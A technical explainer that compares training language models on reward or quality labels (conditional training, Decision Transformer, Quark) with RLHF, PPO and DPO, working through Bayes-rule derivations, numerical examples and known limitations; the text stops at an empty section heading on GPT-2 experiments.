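# Training language models on reward and quality labels as an alternative to RLHF

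## What it means to condition a language model on reward

In conditional training, a language model can learn from text of very uneven quality because each example is labeled with how good it is. The developer scores the examples, adds each score to the model's input as a *reward label* (a special token, a number, a string of attributes or a plain sentence) and trains the model in the ordinary way. When the model is used, its input begins with the *top label*, the label for the best text, and the model continues from there. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the model until its outputs score highly.

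RLHF and conditional training both need a model and a way of scoring text. RLHF trains the model to raise the score, while conditional training places the score before the text as an extra input that helps the model predict the text. It is far from obvious that asking a model for good text should work as well as training it to raise the score.

### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next in existing text becomes more probable. Formally, it minimizes the sum of −log p(next token | all tokens before it). To write, the model draws a token from its distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A good model puts most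 of its probability on Canberra and a little on Sydney and Melbourne, so a random draw will sometimes produce a wrong answer even though the model gave the right one the highest probability. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.

Training a language model to imitate its data does not favor good text over bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

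### RLHF in three steps

The classic RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the project.

1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 further on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. A reward model. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. The team then trained a second network to read a prompt and a response and return one number, with the gap between two numbers giving the log odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. The contractors agreed among themselves only about 73% of the time, so the number is a noisy stand-in for anybody's judgement.
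3. Policy optimization. The model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the model towards answers with high scores.

"Policy" is the field's word for the model's distribution over responses. Call the one before any feedback the base policy. Step 3 then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

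and the result is the reward-optimized policy. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, draw responses from the new policy, take for each the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average. Identical policies score zero. A policy that gives every response it produces twice the old probability stands about 0.69 nats away, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The weight β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the model can drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

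RLHF worked well enough to change industry practice. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The standard algorithm for step 3 is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. It raises the probability of a response that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of one that scored worse. Another network, called the value network or critic, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

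Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the common shortcut, which removes the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to the penalized objective, which expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. They rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward is then β times the log of the response's new probability over its old one, plus a term that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. With that substitution, the reward model's own loss can train the language model directly. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training widens the gap between their log-ratios.

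RLHF is now one of several stages in building a commercial model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a continually revised textbook, Lambert (2025) describes recipes that combine it with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and distillation from specialist models. He also reports that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over simpler methods, though he finds the reasons hard to quantify.

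### The same feedback as a label

Take one prompt, "Why is the sky blue?", and three answers that a reward model has scored between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light. | 0.92 |
| It has to do with light and the air. | 0.55 |
| The sky reflects the sea. | 0.08 |

Cut the scores into three bands, give each band a name, and the training data for conditional training is this:

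```
quality: high | Why is the sky blue? | Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light.
quality: medium | Why is the sky blue? | It has to do with light and the air.
quality: low | Why is the sky blue? | The sky reflects the sea.
```

The model trains on all three strings with the next-token loss and nothing else. At inference, somebody has a new question, and the program in front of the model supplies the label:

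```
quality: high | Why are sunsets red? |
```

Given a label such as "high", the model generates the text that follows. It has trained on many thousands of strings with such labels, and has learned to use the label to predict the text after it, much as a reader can use a headline to predict what an article will say. The label can be an English word or a *reward token*, a new symbol added to the vocabulary to represent one band of scores.

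Other methods would use the same three answers differently. Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the best-scored samples, so it keeps the first answer and discards the other two. DPO forms three preference pairs from the three answers. RLHF with PPO uses the ranking to fit a reward model, then has the language model generate new answers.

Conditional training is simpler than PPO because it needs no value network (critic) and no policy gradient. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) points out that the extra models in reinforcement learning often double the number of parameters to train. Conditional training can also be *offline*, using a fixed dataset, rather than *online*, using fresh samples from the model. Offline training avoids the slow step of generating text, which is the simplification that *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stresses. Conditional training has less of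 an advantage over other methods. GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as the dominant choice for training reasoning models, normalizes rewards within a group of answers and so needs no critic. DPO needs neither a critic nor text generation during training. Conditional training's remaining advantages over DPO are smaller: it can learn from a single scored answer instead of a matched pair, and users can still steer the finished model by changing the reward they condition it on.

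Conditioning on reward lets a model learn from bad examples, which filtering would discard. PPO and DPO also learn from poor answers. The model learns from the third string above that people say the sky reflects the sea, and that this statement belongs under "low". Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* for keeping such text, because removing everything undesirable greatly reduces a model's general ability.

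Conditioning on reward still requires a person or program to score the text, and any scoring mistakes go straight into the labels. The training data must also contain enough good samples under the top label for the model to learn what that label means. If the best answers in the data are mediocre, the model learns to associate the top label with mediocre answers. If a developer then prompts the model with a higher label than any it was trained on, the model must extrapolate, and the training objective guarantees nothing about the result.

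### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand is controllable text generation. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, took about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews and gave each one six labels: length, theme, whether the writer was a professional, whether the voice was personal, whether the sentence used many adjectives, and whether the reviewer's grade was positive, neutral or negative. Correct labels helped their network predict held-out sentences slightly better, improving perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3 (lower is better). Swapping the "personal" label for its opposite raised perplexity to 27.5, while swapping positive for negative raised it only to 24.3, so the label closest to a reward had the weakest effect. One likely reason is that each sentence was labelled with the grade of the whole review, even when that grade didn't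 fit the sentence.

Ficler and Goldberg also ran an early comparison of conditioning and filtering. For filtering, they trained separate models, each on only the sentences that matched a given set of labels. These models sometimes did better than the single conditioned model when there were one or two labels and plenty of matching text. With more labels and less matching text, the conditioned model did better because it could apply what it had learned from some combinations of labels to others.

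CTRL scaled this up to 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text. Its labels, which Keskar and colleagues called control codes, named the source or the task, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, translation, or even a web address. Given an invented web address for a news story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush, Obama or Trump depending on the year in the address. For product reviews, the code could include a star rating. "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. These stars rate the product, and a one-star review can be excellent prose, so they differ from reward labels, which score the text itself.

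That step had a precedent in reinforcement learning, where reward had always been used to rate behaviour. In 2019, two groups working at the same time moved it from the learner's output to its input. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed an agent whose input is a command such as "get so much reward within so much time". The training data comes from hindsight labelling, which takes any stretch of past behaviour, records the reward it earned and the time it took, and trains the agent as if that result had been the command. Every stretch, good or bad, is therefore a correct example of how to carry out some command, and a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples.

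Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. The model is given a command, which specifies how long to act and how much reward to earn. In the simplest form of the method, the probability of taking action A in a given state is the fraction of recorded stretches that began with A, among those that started in that state and matched the command. The team acknowledged that this rule does not formally maximize reward. Reward rose because the training loop kept only the best episodes in memory and then commanded rewards at or somewhat above their average.

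In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) tried two kinds of label, the total return and the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than was typical from that state. They explained the central idea by saying that actions with mediocre results are perfect supervision for a mediocre policy. The advantage label worked better, but computing it required a fitted value function, one of the parts the method was meant to avoid. They also had to design the network so that it could not ignore the label. Even then, a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods.

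*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) became the popular version of this approach. It represents a recorded episode as a sequence of triples, each containing the reward still to come (the *return-to-go*), the state and the action, and trains a GPT-style network to predict the actions. To use the model, the operator enters a desired return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. A model trained only on random walks through a small graph found shortest paths. On four Atari games, Decision Transformer roughly matched a leading offline method in three but scored far lower in the fourth, Qbert, with 15 points against 104 on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

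Chen and colleagues also compared the Decision Transformer with plain imitators trained on only the top 10, 25 or 40% of the data, a comparison that bears directly on language models. With plentiful data, the best of these imitators did about as well as the Decision Transformer on most tasks. Much of the label's benefit therefore came from picking out a good subset of the data, though with the label nobody needed to know in advance which subset to keep.

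*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how Emmons and colleagues later dropped the transformer and conditioned a small ordinary network on the desired return. The survey also describes a flaw that no architecture fixes. When outcomes depend partly on luck, asking for a high return selects actions that sometimes produce very high returns, which may not be the actions with the highest average return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies the central limitation as difficulty with *stitching*, which means joining a good opening from one recorded attempt to a good ending from another.

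Conditioning on reward is simpler for a single chatbot answer. In the usual RLHF set-up, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the response does not determine the next prompt. There are therefore no separate turns to stitch together, and the only randomness between the last token and the score is any noise the scorer adds.

For language models, a reward label can enter at four places:

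- In a fine-tuning loop, where the model writes samples, a scorer sorts them, and each band gets its own reward token. This is the design of Quark.
- In pretraining, where Korbak and colleagues mark individual sentences or lines of code as good or bad from the first day of training.
- In supervised fine-tuning on rated conversations, where SteerLM replaces the single score with a string of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, humor and toxicity.
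- In ordinary language, where a written comment on an answer takes the place of the number.

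## Which responses the top label asks for

The same probability theory describes the result whichever of these four places a reward label enters. With unlimited data and a network that fits it exactly, a model given the top label writes each response as often as that response appeared under the top label in training. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula closely related to the one for the policy that RLHF aims at.

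### Bayes' rule with a reward label

Let x be the prompt and y a complete response. Let p(y | x) be the probability of that response in the training data, ignoring labels, and p(label | x, y) the probability that the scorer gives it the label in question. Then

```
p(y | x, label) = p(y | x) × p(label | x, y) / p(label | x)
```

The denominator is the share of all responses to x that carry the label. It is the same for every response, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response therefore keeps its old probability, multiplied by its chance of earning the label. (SteerLM 2.0, a later version of SteerLM, trains explicitly towards this distribution.)

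When the model wrote the training responses itself, p(y | x) is the base policy. When they came from web pages or another chatbot, p(y | x) describes that source, and the top label leads the model to produce responses like the best ones from it.

Most developers assign labels by a cutoff (a hard band), so p(label | x, y) is 1 for responses inside the band and 0 for all others. A hard top-10% label removes nine-tenths of the probability and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by ten, whether that response is just above the cutoff or the best in the data.

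A model cannot sample from the formula directly because, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, the scorer needs a finished response, while the model writes one token at a time. The model therefore has to learn a version for unfinished text, which multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the factor by which that token changes the chance of earning the label. Suppose that 30% of answers to the sky question earn "high", but only 3% of those that begin with "The sea" do. After the label "high", that opening should become ten times rarer. A network that fits the labelled data well must therefore have learned much the same estimate that PPO gets from its critic.

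### The formula behind RLHF

RLHF's penalized objective has an exact solution, the one from which DPO starts. With r(x, y) for the reward and Z for whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, the reward-optimized policy is

```
p*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z
```

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a general form of the two-line proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ p*) for any policy π. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals p*.

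This closely resembles the formula for labels, with exp(r/β) in place of the chance of earning the label. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this resemblance is the right way to understand RLHF. The base policy is a prior, the reward is evidence, and the reward-optimized policy is the prior updated on that evidence. Their appendix makes the connection exact for rewards that are never above zero by defining a label "optimal" that a text earns with probability exp(r). Using Bayes' rule to condition the base policy on this label then gives the reward-optimized policy for β = 1.

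The same trick works for any reward with a maximum. Subtract the highest possible reward, divide by β, and hand out the label by a weighted coin toss:

```
p(label | x, y) = exp((r(x, y) − r_max) / β)
```

The best response always gets the label. A response whose reward is β lower gets it 37% of the time, and one 2β lower gets it 14% of the time. A model that learned this soft label perfectly would be the reward-optimized policy, without any reinforcement learning.

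Luo and colleagues argue the converse, that conditioning on any label gives the best policy for some KL-penalized reward, namely log p(label | x, y) with β = 1. For a hard band, that reward is zero inside the band and minus infinity outside it. So a model conditioned on a hard top band is also a reward-optimized policy, but its reward depends only on whether a response falls in the band.

For some tasks, all that matters is whether a response is acceptable. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The natural target gives zero probability to every text that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged, which is what a hard band does. A hard band also suits math answers that are either right or wrong. But helpfulness comes in degrees, so a hard band discards some of the information in the scores.

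Even when conditional training and RLHF have the same target distribution, a network that can't fit it exactly will tend to err differently under each. Conditional training uses next-token prediction, which minimizes KL(target ‖ model). This divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to responses in the data, so the model tends to spread too widely and produce some mediocre text. The RLHF objective minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which becomes large if the model writes responses that are improbable under the target, so the model tends to lose some of the good responses.

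### Four responses and two policies

This example compares a hard band with the exponential formula for a prompt with four possible responses. The last two columns give the probability of each response under each policy.

| Response | Reward | Base policy | Top-10% label | Exponential, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.017 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.102 |
| C | 2 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.374 |
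| D | 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.507 |
| *Mean reward* | | 0.51 | 2.10 | 2.37 |
| *KL from base, in nats* | | 0 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

C and D together make up the top 10%. The label multiplies both of their probabilities by ten and rules out every other response, so C remains nine times as probable as D, and the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The exponential formula gives almost the same KL divergence and an average reward about 0.27 higher. The small difference in KL divergence doesn't explain the higher reward, because when β is raised to about 0.406, the exponential policy's divergence is exactly 2.30 nats and its average reward is still 2.35.

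The exponential policy does better because small shifts in probability can improve on the label's policy. Moving a little probability from C to D gains one unit of reward per unit of probability moved, and at first it doesn't increase the KL, because the label has boosted both responses by the same factor. Moving a little back to B loses some reward but reduces the KL very quickly at first, because B had zero probability. That reduction can leave room to move more probability from C to D. Under the exponential policy, no such combination of shifts helps, because a small shift between any two responses adds 1/β nats of KL for each unit of reward gained.

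*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that no policy can achieve a higher average reward than the exponential formula gives at the same KL divergence.

One reason to use hard bands anyway is that they give the model more top-labeled examples to learn from. Under the soft label for β = 0.4, D always gets the label, C gets it 8% of the time, and A and B almost never do. Out of 1,000 samples from the base policy, about 20 would carry the soft label, and ten of those would be copies of D. The hard label would give the model 100 examples. The soft label's extra reward comes from favoring the rarest response, and a finite dataset contains the least information about rare responses.

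The other reason is that scorers make mistakes. A fifth response in the example might be gibberish with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 that the reward model mistakenly scores at 6. The top-10% label multiplies its probability by ten, like everything else in the band, so the gibberish turns up once in a thousand responses. The exponential formula with β = 0.4 multiplies its weight by e^15, about 3.3 million, and the gibberish makes up more than 90% of the output. In practice, PPO has to sample the gibberish before it can reinforce it, and it may never do so. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the true reward lost by optimizing a flawed stand-in grows exponentially with the scorer's error divided by β. A top-1/K label can't multiply any response's probability by more than K, however wrong the scorer is. AI safety researchers have long proposed sampling from a top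 fraction for this reason, under the name *quantilization*.

So the same property makes the method worse at maximizing the reward and safer against a bad reward. Which effect matters more depends on how much one trusts the scorer.

### How far the top label moves the model

More generally, if the developer sorts the responses to each prompt into K equal groups with no ties, the top label multiplies the probability of each response in the top group by K, and the KL divergence is ln K. That is 2.30 nats for ten groups and 4.61 for a hundred. Ties reduce the divergence. If 30% of a model's math answers are correct and correctness is the only score, sorting them into ten groups requires breaking ties at random, so the top label means only that an answer is correct. The divergence is then ln(1/0.3), about 1.2 nats, and adding more groups doesn't increase it.

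The natural yardstick is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It needs no training, only n times the work for each answer. Researchers long gave its KL divergence as

```
ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is close to exact for long responses, where the same text almost never comes up twice in n draws.

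By that formula, best-of-10 is 1.40 nats from the base policy, compared with 2.30 for a top-10% label. For large n, best-of-n is about one nat closer to the base than a top-1/n label. But the label also selects more strongly, so comparing the two at equal n isn't quite fair. A random response from the top tenth beats a random response from the base policy 95% of the time. Best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time when there are no ties, so it needs 19 draws to reach 95%. Best-of-19 is 2.00 nats from the base policy, which is still closer than the label.

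Best-of-n is more efficient because it has no hard cutoff. It favors the best response over merely good ones, and it makes mediocre responses rare without eliminating them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the base policy to the best-of-n policy, is at most n − 1 − ln n. For a perfectly learned hard band, that divergence is infinite because the label gives some ordinary responses zero probability.

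In the four-response example, best-of-35 has an average reward of 2.27 at 2.31 nats. That reward is most of the way from the hard label's 2.10 to the exponential policy's 2.35. The formula overestimates the nats at 2.58 because D and C are likely to appear more than once among the 35 responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier proofs that best-of-n and the exponential policy become equivalent as n grows.

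Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close real methods come to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from the base model. They computed this limit from 10,000 base-model samples per prompt, for one model writing summaries and another avoiding harmful answers. Best-of-n was at or near the limit throughout, though it needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest divergences. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below the limit, even after an extensive search for good settings.

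The reward-optimized policy in the four-response example is the one RLHF aims at, and actual RLHF falls short of it. A label-conditioned model can therefore do worse than the exponential formula in theory and still perform as well as PPO or better, so only measured comparisons can show whether it beats PPO.

### What the data has to contain

So far we have assumed perfect training on unlimited data. Even then, neither formula can produce a response whose original probability was zero, because both multiply that probability. With finite data, responses with low but nonzero probability can also be missed. If we draw 100 responses to the four-response prompt, there is a 37% chance that none of them is D, in which case the top label means C. Online reinforcement learning can partly overcome this by drawing new samples from a policy that has already improved, which a single round of conditional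 training on a fixed dataset can't do.

If someone trains a model on numerical labels and then requests a reward of 4 when no response earned more than 3, the formula for the ideal policy divides zero by zero. Whatever the model writes after "reward: 4" is therefore extrapolation. Luo and colleagues likewise note that, with written feedback, the ideal policy exists only for labels that some response could have received.

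A subtler problem is that ranking responses to different prompts together can make the label depend more on the prompt and less on the response. Suppose the developer pools 1,000 responses to an easy prompt with 1,000 to a hard one and labels the best 200 "high", and 190 of those answer the easy prompt. For the easy prompt, "high" then means roughly the top fifth, a mild selection at 1.66 nats. For the hard prompt, it means the top 1%, at 4.61 nats, and the model has only ten examples to learn it from. The average is 3.13 nats, compared with 2.30 if the developer had ranked each prompt's responses separately. Pooling can never bring the average below ln K, and any difference between prompts in the share of responses labeled "high" raises it.

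Worse, the model has learned least about the label on the hard prompt, where the label matters most. If no answer to that prompt made the pooled top tenth, the formula again divides zero by zero, and the network must extrapolate from what "high" meant on other prompts. Mixing tasks adds to the problem because a shared scale favors some subjects over others. Luo and colleagues observe that praise is much easier to earn on a simple math problem than on a difficult coding task.

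Ranking responses separately for each prompt fixes these problems, but it requires several responses to the same prompt, which pretraining text doesn't offer. It also gives one response the top label even when every response is wrong, so "high" comes to mean "the best available for this prompt".

### Luck

In the examples so far, a given response always earned the same reward. When chance also affects the reward, the model favors responses that scored well by luck, as mentioned earlier, and no amount of data fixes this.

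Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a tiny game to isolate it. An agent chooses one of three actions, and the recorded data contains each a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. The second gamble never pays exactly 1. Now ask for a reward of 1. By Bayes' rule, each action counts in proportion to how often it led to that reward:

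- safe action: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- first gamble: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6
- second gamble: 1/3 × 0 = 0

So the agent takes the safe action two-thirds of the time and the first gamble one-third of the time. Its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, even though it was conditioned on a reward of 1 and the safe action reliably gives 1. In the data, winning gambles have the same label as good decisions and losing gambles have a different one, so conditioning on a reward of 1 teaches the agent to gamble without accounting for the losses.

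A Decision Transformer trained on the game earned about −0.02 with the requested return that worked best, although a return of 1 was available. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the same kind of agent won at most 57% of the time. Training it on all five million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not help.

The soft label has this problem too. Suppose a safe action always gets a reward of 0.8, while a gamble gets 1 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, and the base policy picks each half the time. With β = 0.1, the reward-optimized policy depends on the actions' average rewards, 0.8 and 0.2, and takes the safe one 99.8% of the time. The soft label depends on the reward actually received, and the exponential magnifies the wins, so a model conditioned on that label gambles about 60% of the time. The equivalence between the soft label and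 RLHF therefore holds only when the response fully determines the reward.

Paster and colleagues prove that asking for a result works reliably only if the label carries no information about how chance events will turn out. To remove that information, they group recorded attempts with similar behavior and label each attempt with its group's average return instead of its own. In the gambling game, the first gamble is then labeled −2.5 whether it won or lost, and their agent learned to take the safe action every time. In the game 2048, its win rate rose to 81%.

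Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how much has to go right in general. They assume that the recorded policy achieves the requested return with a probability of at least α from every starting point (coverage), and that at each step the world departs from its predictable course with a probability of at most ε (near-determinism). The requested return must also shrink by each reward as it arrives, as in Decision Transformer. For a task of H steps that each pay between 0 and 1, the shortfall between the return requested and the return achieved is then at most

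```
ε × (1/α + 2) × H²
```

With ten steps, a 1% chance of a surprise at each step and 10% coverage, the bound is 12, but the total reward is at most 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and many real tasks will go better, but the paper also gives problems where the bound is tight up to a constant factor. Picking a more modest target doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but the recorded policy chose the bad one 90% of the time, so successes came equally often from each action. An agent asked to succeed therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, when it could have succeeded 90% of the time.

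Coverage can fail badly even when a task involves no luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe such a task, which begins with a choice between two routes. The better route can give a reward of 1 per step, but the recorded policy took the rewarded action there only a tenth of the time. The worse route can give 0.5 per step, and the policy took the rewarded action there half the time. Each extra point of return is therefore ten times rarer in the records on the better route, but only four times rarer on the worse one, so asking for any ordinary return favors the worse route. Only a return above half the number of steps, which the worse route can't reach, picks out the better one. In a 20-step task, such a return occurs at most once in ten billion attempts. A method that learns the value of individual steps, as standard reinforcement learning does, can identify the better route from far less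 data.

When a fixed reward model scores a single chatbot answer, luck doesn't affect the score, so ε and the bound are both zero however long the answer is. The remaining condition is coverage, which means the base policy has to produce top-band responses to the prompt often enough for the data to include some.

If the scorer is noisy, luck again partly determines which answers get the top label. When a single human rater supplies the score, an answer that splits opinion may reach the top band more often than one everyone finds rather good, and the label will then favor the divisive answer. A simple fix is to average several ratings before assigning the label, which is the same idea as labelling by average return.

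The whole problem returns when a model uses tools or works over many turns. Web searches fail, users change their minds, and a sloppy patch to a program sometimes passes the tests. The algebra still works for entire episodes, but an episode includes the search results and the user's replies, and the model can reweight only its own outputs. An agent conditioned on complete success may learn to act as if the search will work. Coverage is also worse on long tasks, because each step that could go wrong makes flawless runs rarer.

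### Turning the label up

A developer who finds the top label too weak can exaggerate its effect when the model is in use. The technique, *classifier-free guidance*, comes from image generation. During training, the developer leaves out the label on a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to write both with it and without it. *CODA* (2026) describes this recipe for diffusion models, the kind that generate images, here applied to recorded behaviour. At use time, the program runs the network both ways and pushes the result further in the direction in which the label moved it. *ACG* (2025), which uses guidance to make robots follow instructions, writes the guided policy as

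```
guided(y | x) ∝ p(y | x, label) × ( p(y | x, label) / p(y | x) )^λ
```

where ∝ means "proportional to" and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 this is ordinary conditioning.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets is proportional to p(label | x, y), so the guided policy is proportional to p(y | x) × p(label | x, y)^(1+λ). For the soft label, raising the label's probability to the power 1+λ is the same as dividing β by 1+λ. Guidance with λ = 1 therefore lowers β from 0.4 to 0.2. In the four-response example, this raises the mean reward from 2.37 to 2.94 and the KL divergence from 2.35 to 4.25 nats. Varying λ gives the developer a family of reward-optimized policies from one trained model. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) develops this connection for reinforcement learning and stresses that the user can choose the degree of improvement at test time,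 without retraining.

By the same algebra, guidance on whole responses has no effect with a hard band. Each response's probability of getting the top label is either one or zero, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so C and D stay at 0.90 and 0.10.

Language models, however, apply guidance at each token, before the response's band is determined. Suppose a response has two equally likely openings, and half of the responses with the first opening reach the top band, compared with a tenth of those with the second. With the plain label, the model uses the first opening five times as often as the second, or 83% of the time. With λ = 1, the odds rise to 25 to 1, and the model uses the first opening 96% of the time. Token-level guidance therefore favours openings that are more likely to lead to the top band, even though it can't rank the finished responses within that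 band.

In code, this is a small change to the logits, the scores the network gives each possible next token. *GATS* (2024) computes the logits with and without the condition, subtracts the second set from the first, and adds λ times the difference to the logits computed with the condition. It conditions an agent on a written instruction instead of a reward. With the instruction hidden in 2% of training cases and λ set to 0.5, guidance consistently improved the agent's performance.

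Guidance requires running the network twice for every token. *CODA* notes that stronger guidance makes samples follow the condition more closely but also makes them less diverse, as the 96% in the example would suggest. Guidance also magnifies any mistakes in what the network learned about the label. If "high" went mostly to long answers in training, stronger guidance will produce longer answers.

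## Reward tokens updated in a loop

Guidance only amplifies what a model has learned from its data. To get better responses than the data contains, a developer has to sample new ones from the model, score them and train on them. Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, does this with reward tokens. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that Quark beat PPO at making GPT-2 less toxic. A related loop is now used to train robots to fold laundry.

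### One round of Quark

Quark needs a pretrained model, a set of prompts, a scorer and K reward tokens. The original model answers the prompts once, which starts a pool of scored samples. Each round then has four steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts again, with the top token in front of each prompt.
2. The scorer rates the new answers, and they join the pool.
3. Quark sorts the entire pool, old samples and new, and cuts it into K quantiles. Every sample gets the token for the quantile it now falls in.
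4. The model trains on samples from all K quantiles, drawing equally from each.

For a sample y in quantile k, training maximizes

```
log p_new(y | x, token k) − β × Σ KL( p_old ‖ p_new )
```

The left-hand term is the usual next-token objective. In the penalty, p_old is the frozen original model's next-token distribution without any reward token, and p_new is the distribution of the model being trained. The sum runs over the positions in y. This KL divergence has the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so it is large when the model being trained assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

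The effect is easy to work out for a single position. If q is the distribution of next tokens in quantile k's samples, the objective is highest when

```
p_new = (q + β × p_old) / (1 + β)
```

With β = 0.05, the setting for toxicity, that is about 95% of the quantile's distribution and 5% of the original model's. No token can fall below 1/21 of its original probability, so the penalty softens the hard edge of the band. (The code listing in the appendix by Lu and colleagues hands the two distributions to the software's KL function in the order that computes the opposite direction, so the experiments may not have followed the formula as written.)

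The table shows an invented round with three quantiles. The prompt is "My neighbor's dog barks all night and", and the scorer gives 1 to inoffensive text and 0 to toxic text. The original model wrote the six samples labeled in the third column. After training on them, the model wrote the other three when given the token "high".

| Continuation | Score | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
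| he is a worthless idiot. | 0.05 | low | low |
| I hate the stupid thing. | 0.20 | low | low |
| it's driving me insane, damn it. | 0.40 | middle | low |
| nobody on our street can stand it. | 0.55 | middle | middle |
| I'm sick of it. | 0.70 | high | middle |
| I wish it would stop. | 0.75 | new | middle |
| I haven't slept much. | 0.80 | high | high |
| I might talk to him about it. | 0.85 | new | high |
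| we're trying to find out what's wrong. | 0.95 | new | high |

### Why the labels have to move

"I'm sick of it" was among the best samples before the round and is now in the middle, so the model will train on it with a different token in front. The average score of the "high" samples has risen from 0.75 to 0.87. If the developer had kept the old cutoff of 0.70 for "high", the average would be 0.81.

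The difference grows as the loop continues. Suppose the next three samples score 0.88, 0.92 and 0.97. With relabeling, the "high" quantile now averages 0.93 and contains none of the original model's samples. With the fixed cutoff, it averages 0.85, and eight of the twelve samples in the pool are "high". Once nearly everything the model writes scores above a fixed cutoff, asking for "high" no longer selects its better samples, and the model stops improving.

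Relabeling also means that every token comes to represent better text. On toxicity prompts, Lu and colleagues found that the model's text became steadily less toxic over training whichever token it was conditioned on, including the worst one. At any point in training, a higher token still gave less toxic text than a lower one.

Sorting samples from all prompts together brings back the problem of mixing prompts, since a prompt that almost always leads to an insult will have few samples in the top quantile at first. The loop can help because each round adds another response to that prompt, generated with the top reward token.

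The loop weakens a protection against bad scorers, though. With five quantiles, one round of training can raise a response's probability at most fivefold, but later rounds select from a pool that earlier rounds have already shifted, so the increases can compound. Suppose that every round adds a batch as large as the original one, that Quark ranks each prompt's samples separately, and that the model fits the top fifth exactly. The limit is then 15-fold after two rounds and 35-fold after three. In the toxicity experiment, Quark sampled new text sixteen times, and the limit after sixteen rounds is 4,845-fold. Keeping the old samples greatly slows this growth. If Quark emptied the pool before each round, the limit after sixteen rounds would be 5^16, or about 150 billion.

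### The GPT-2 experiments

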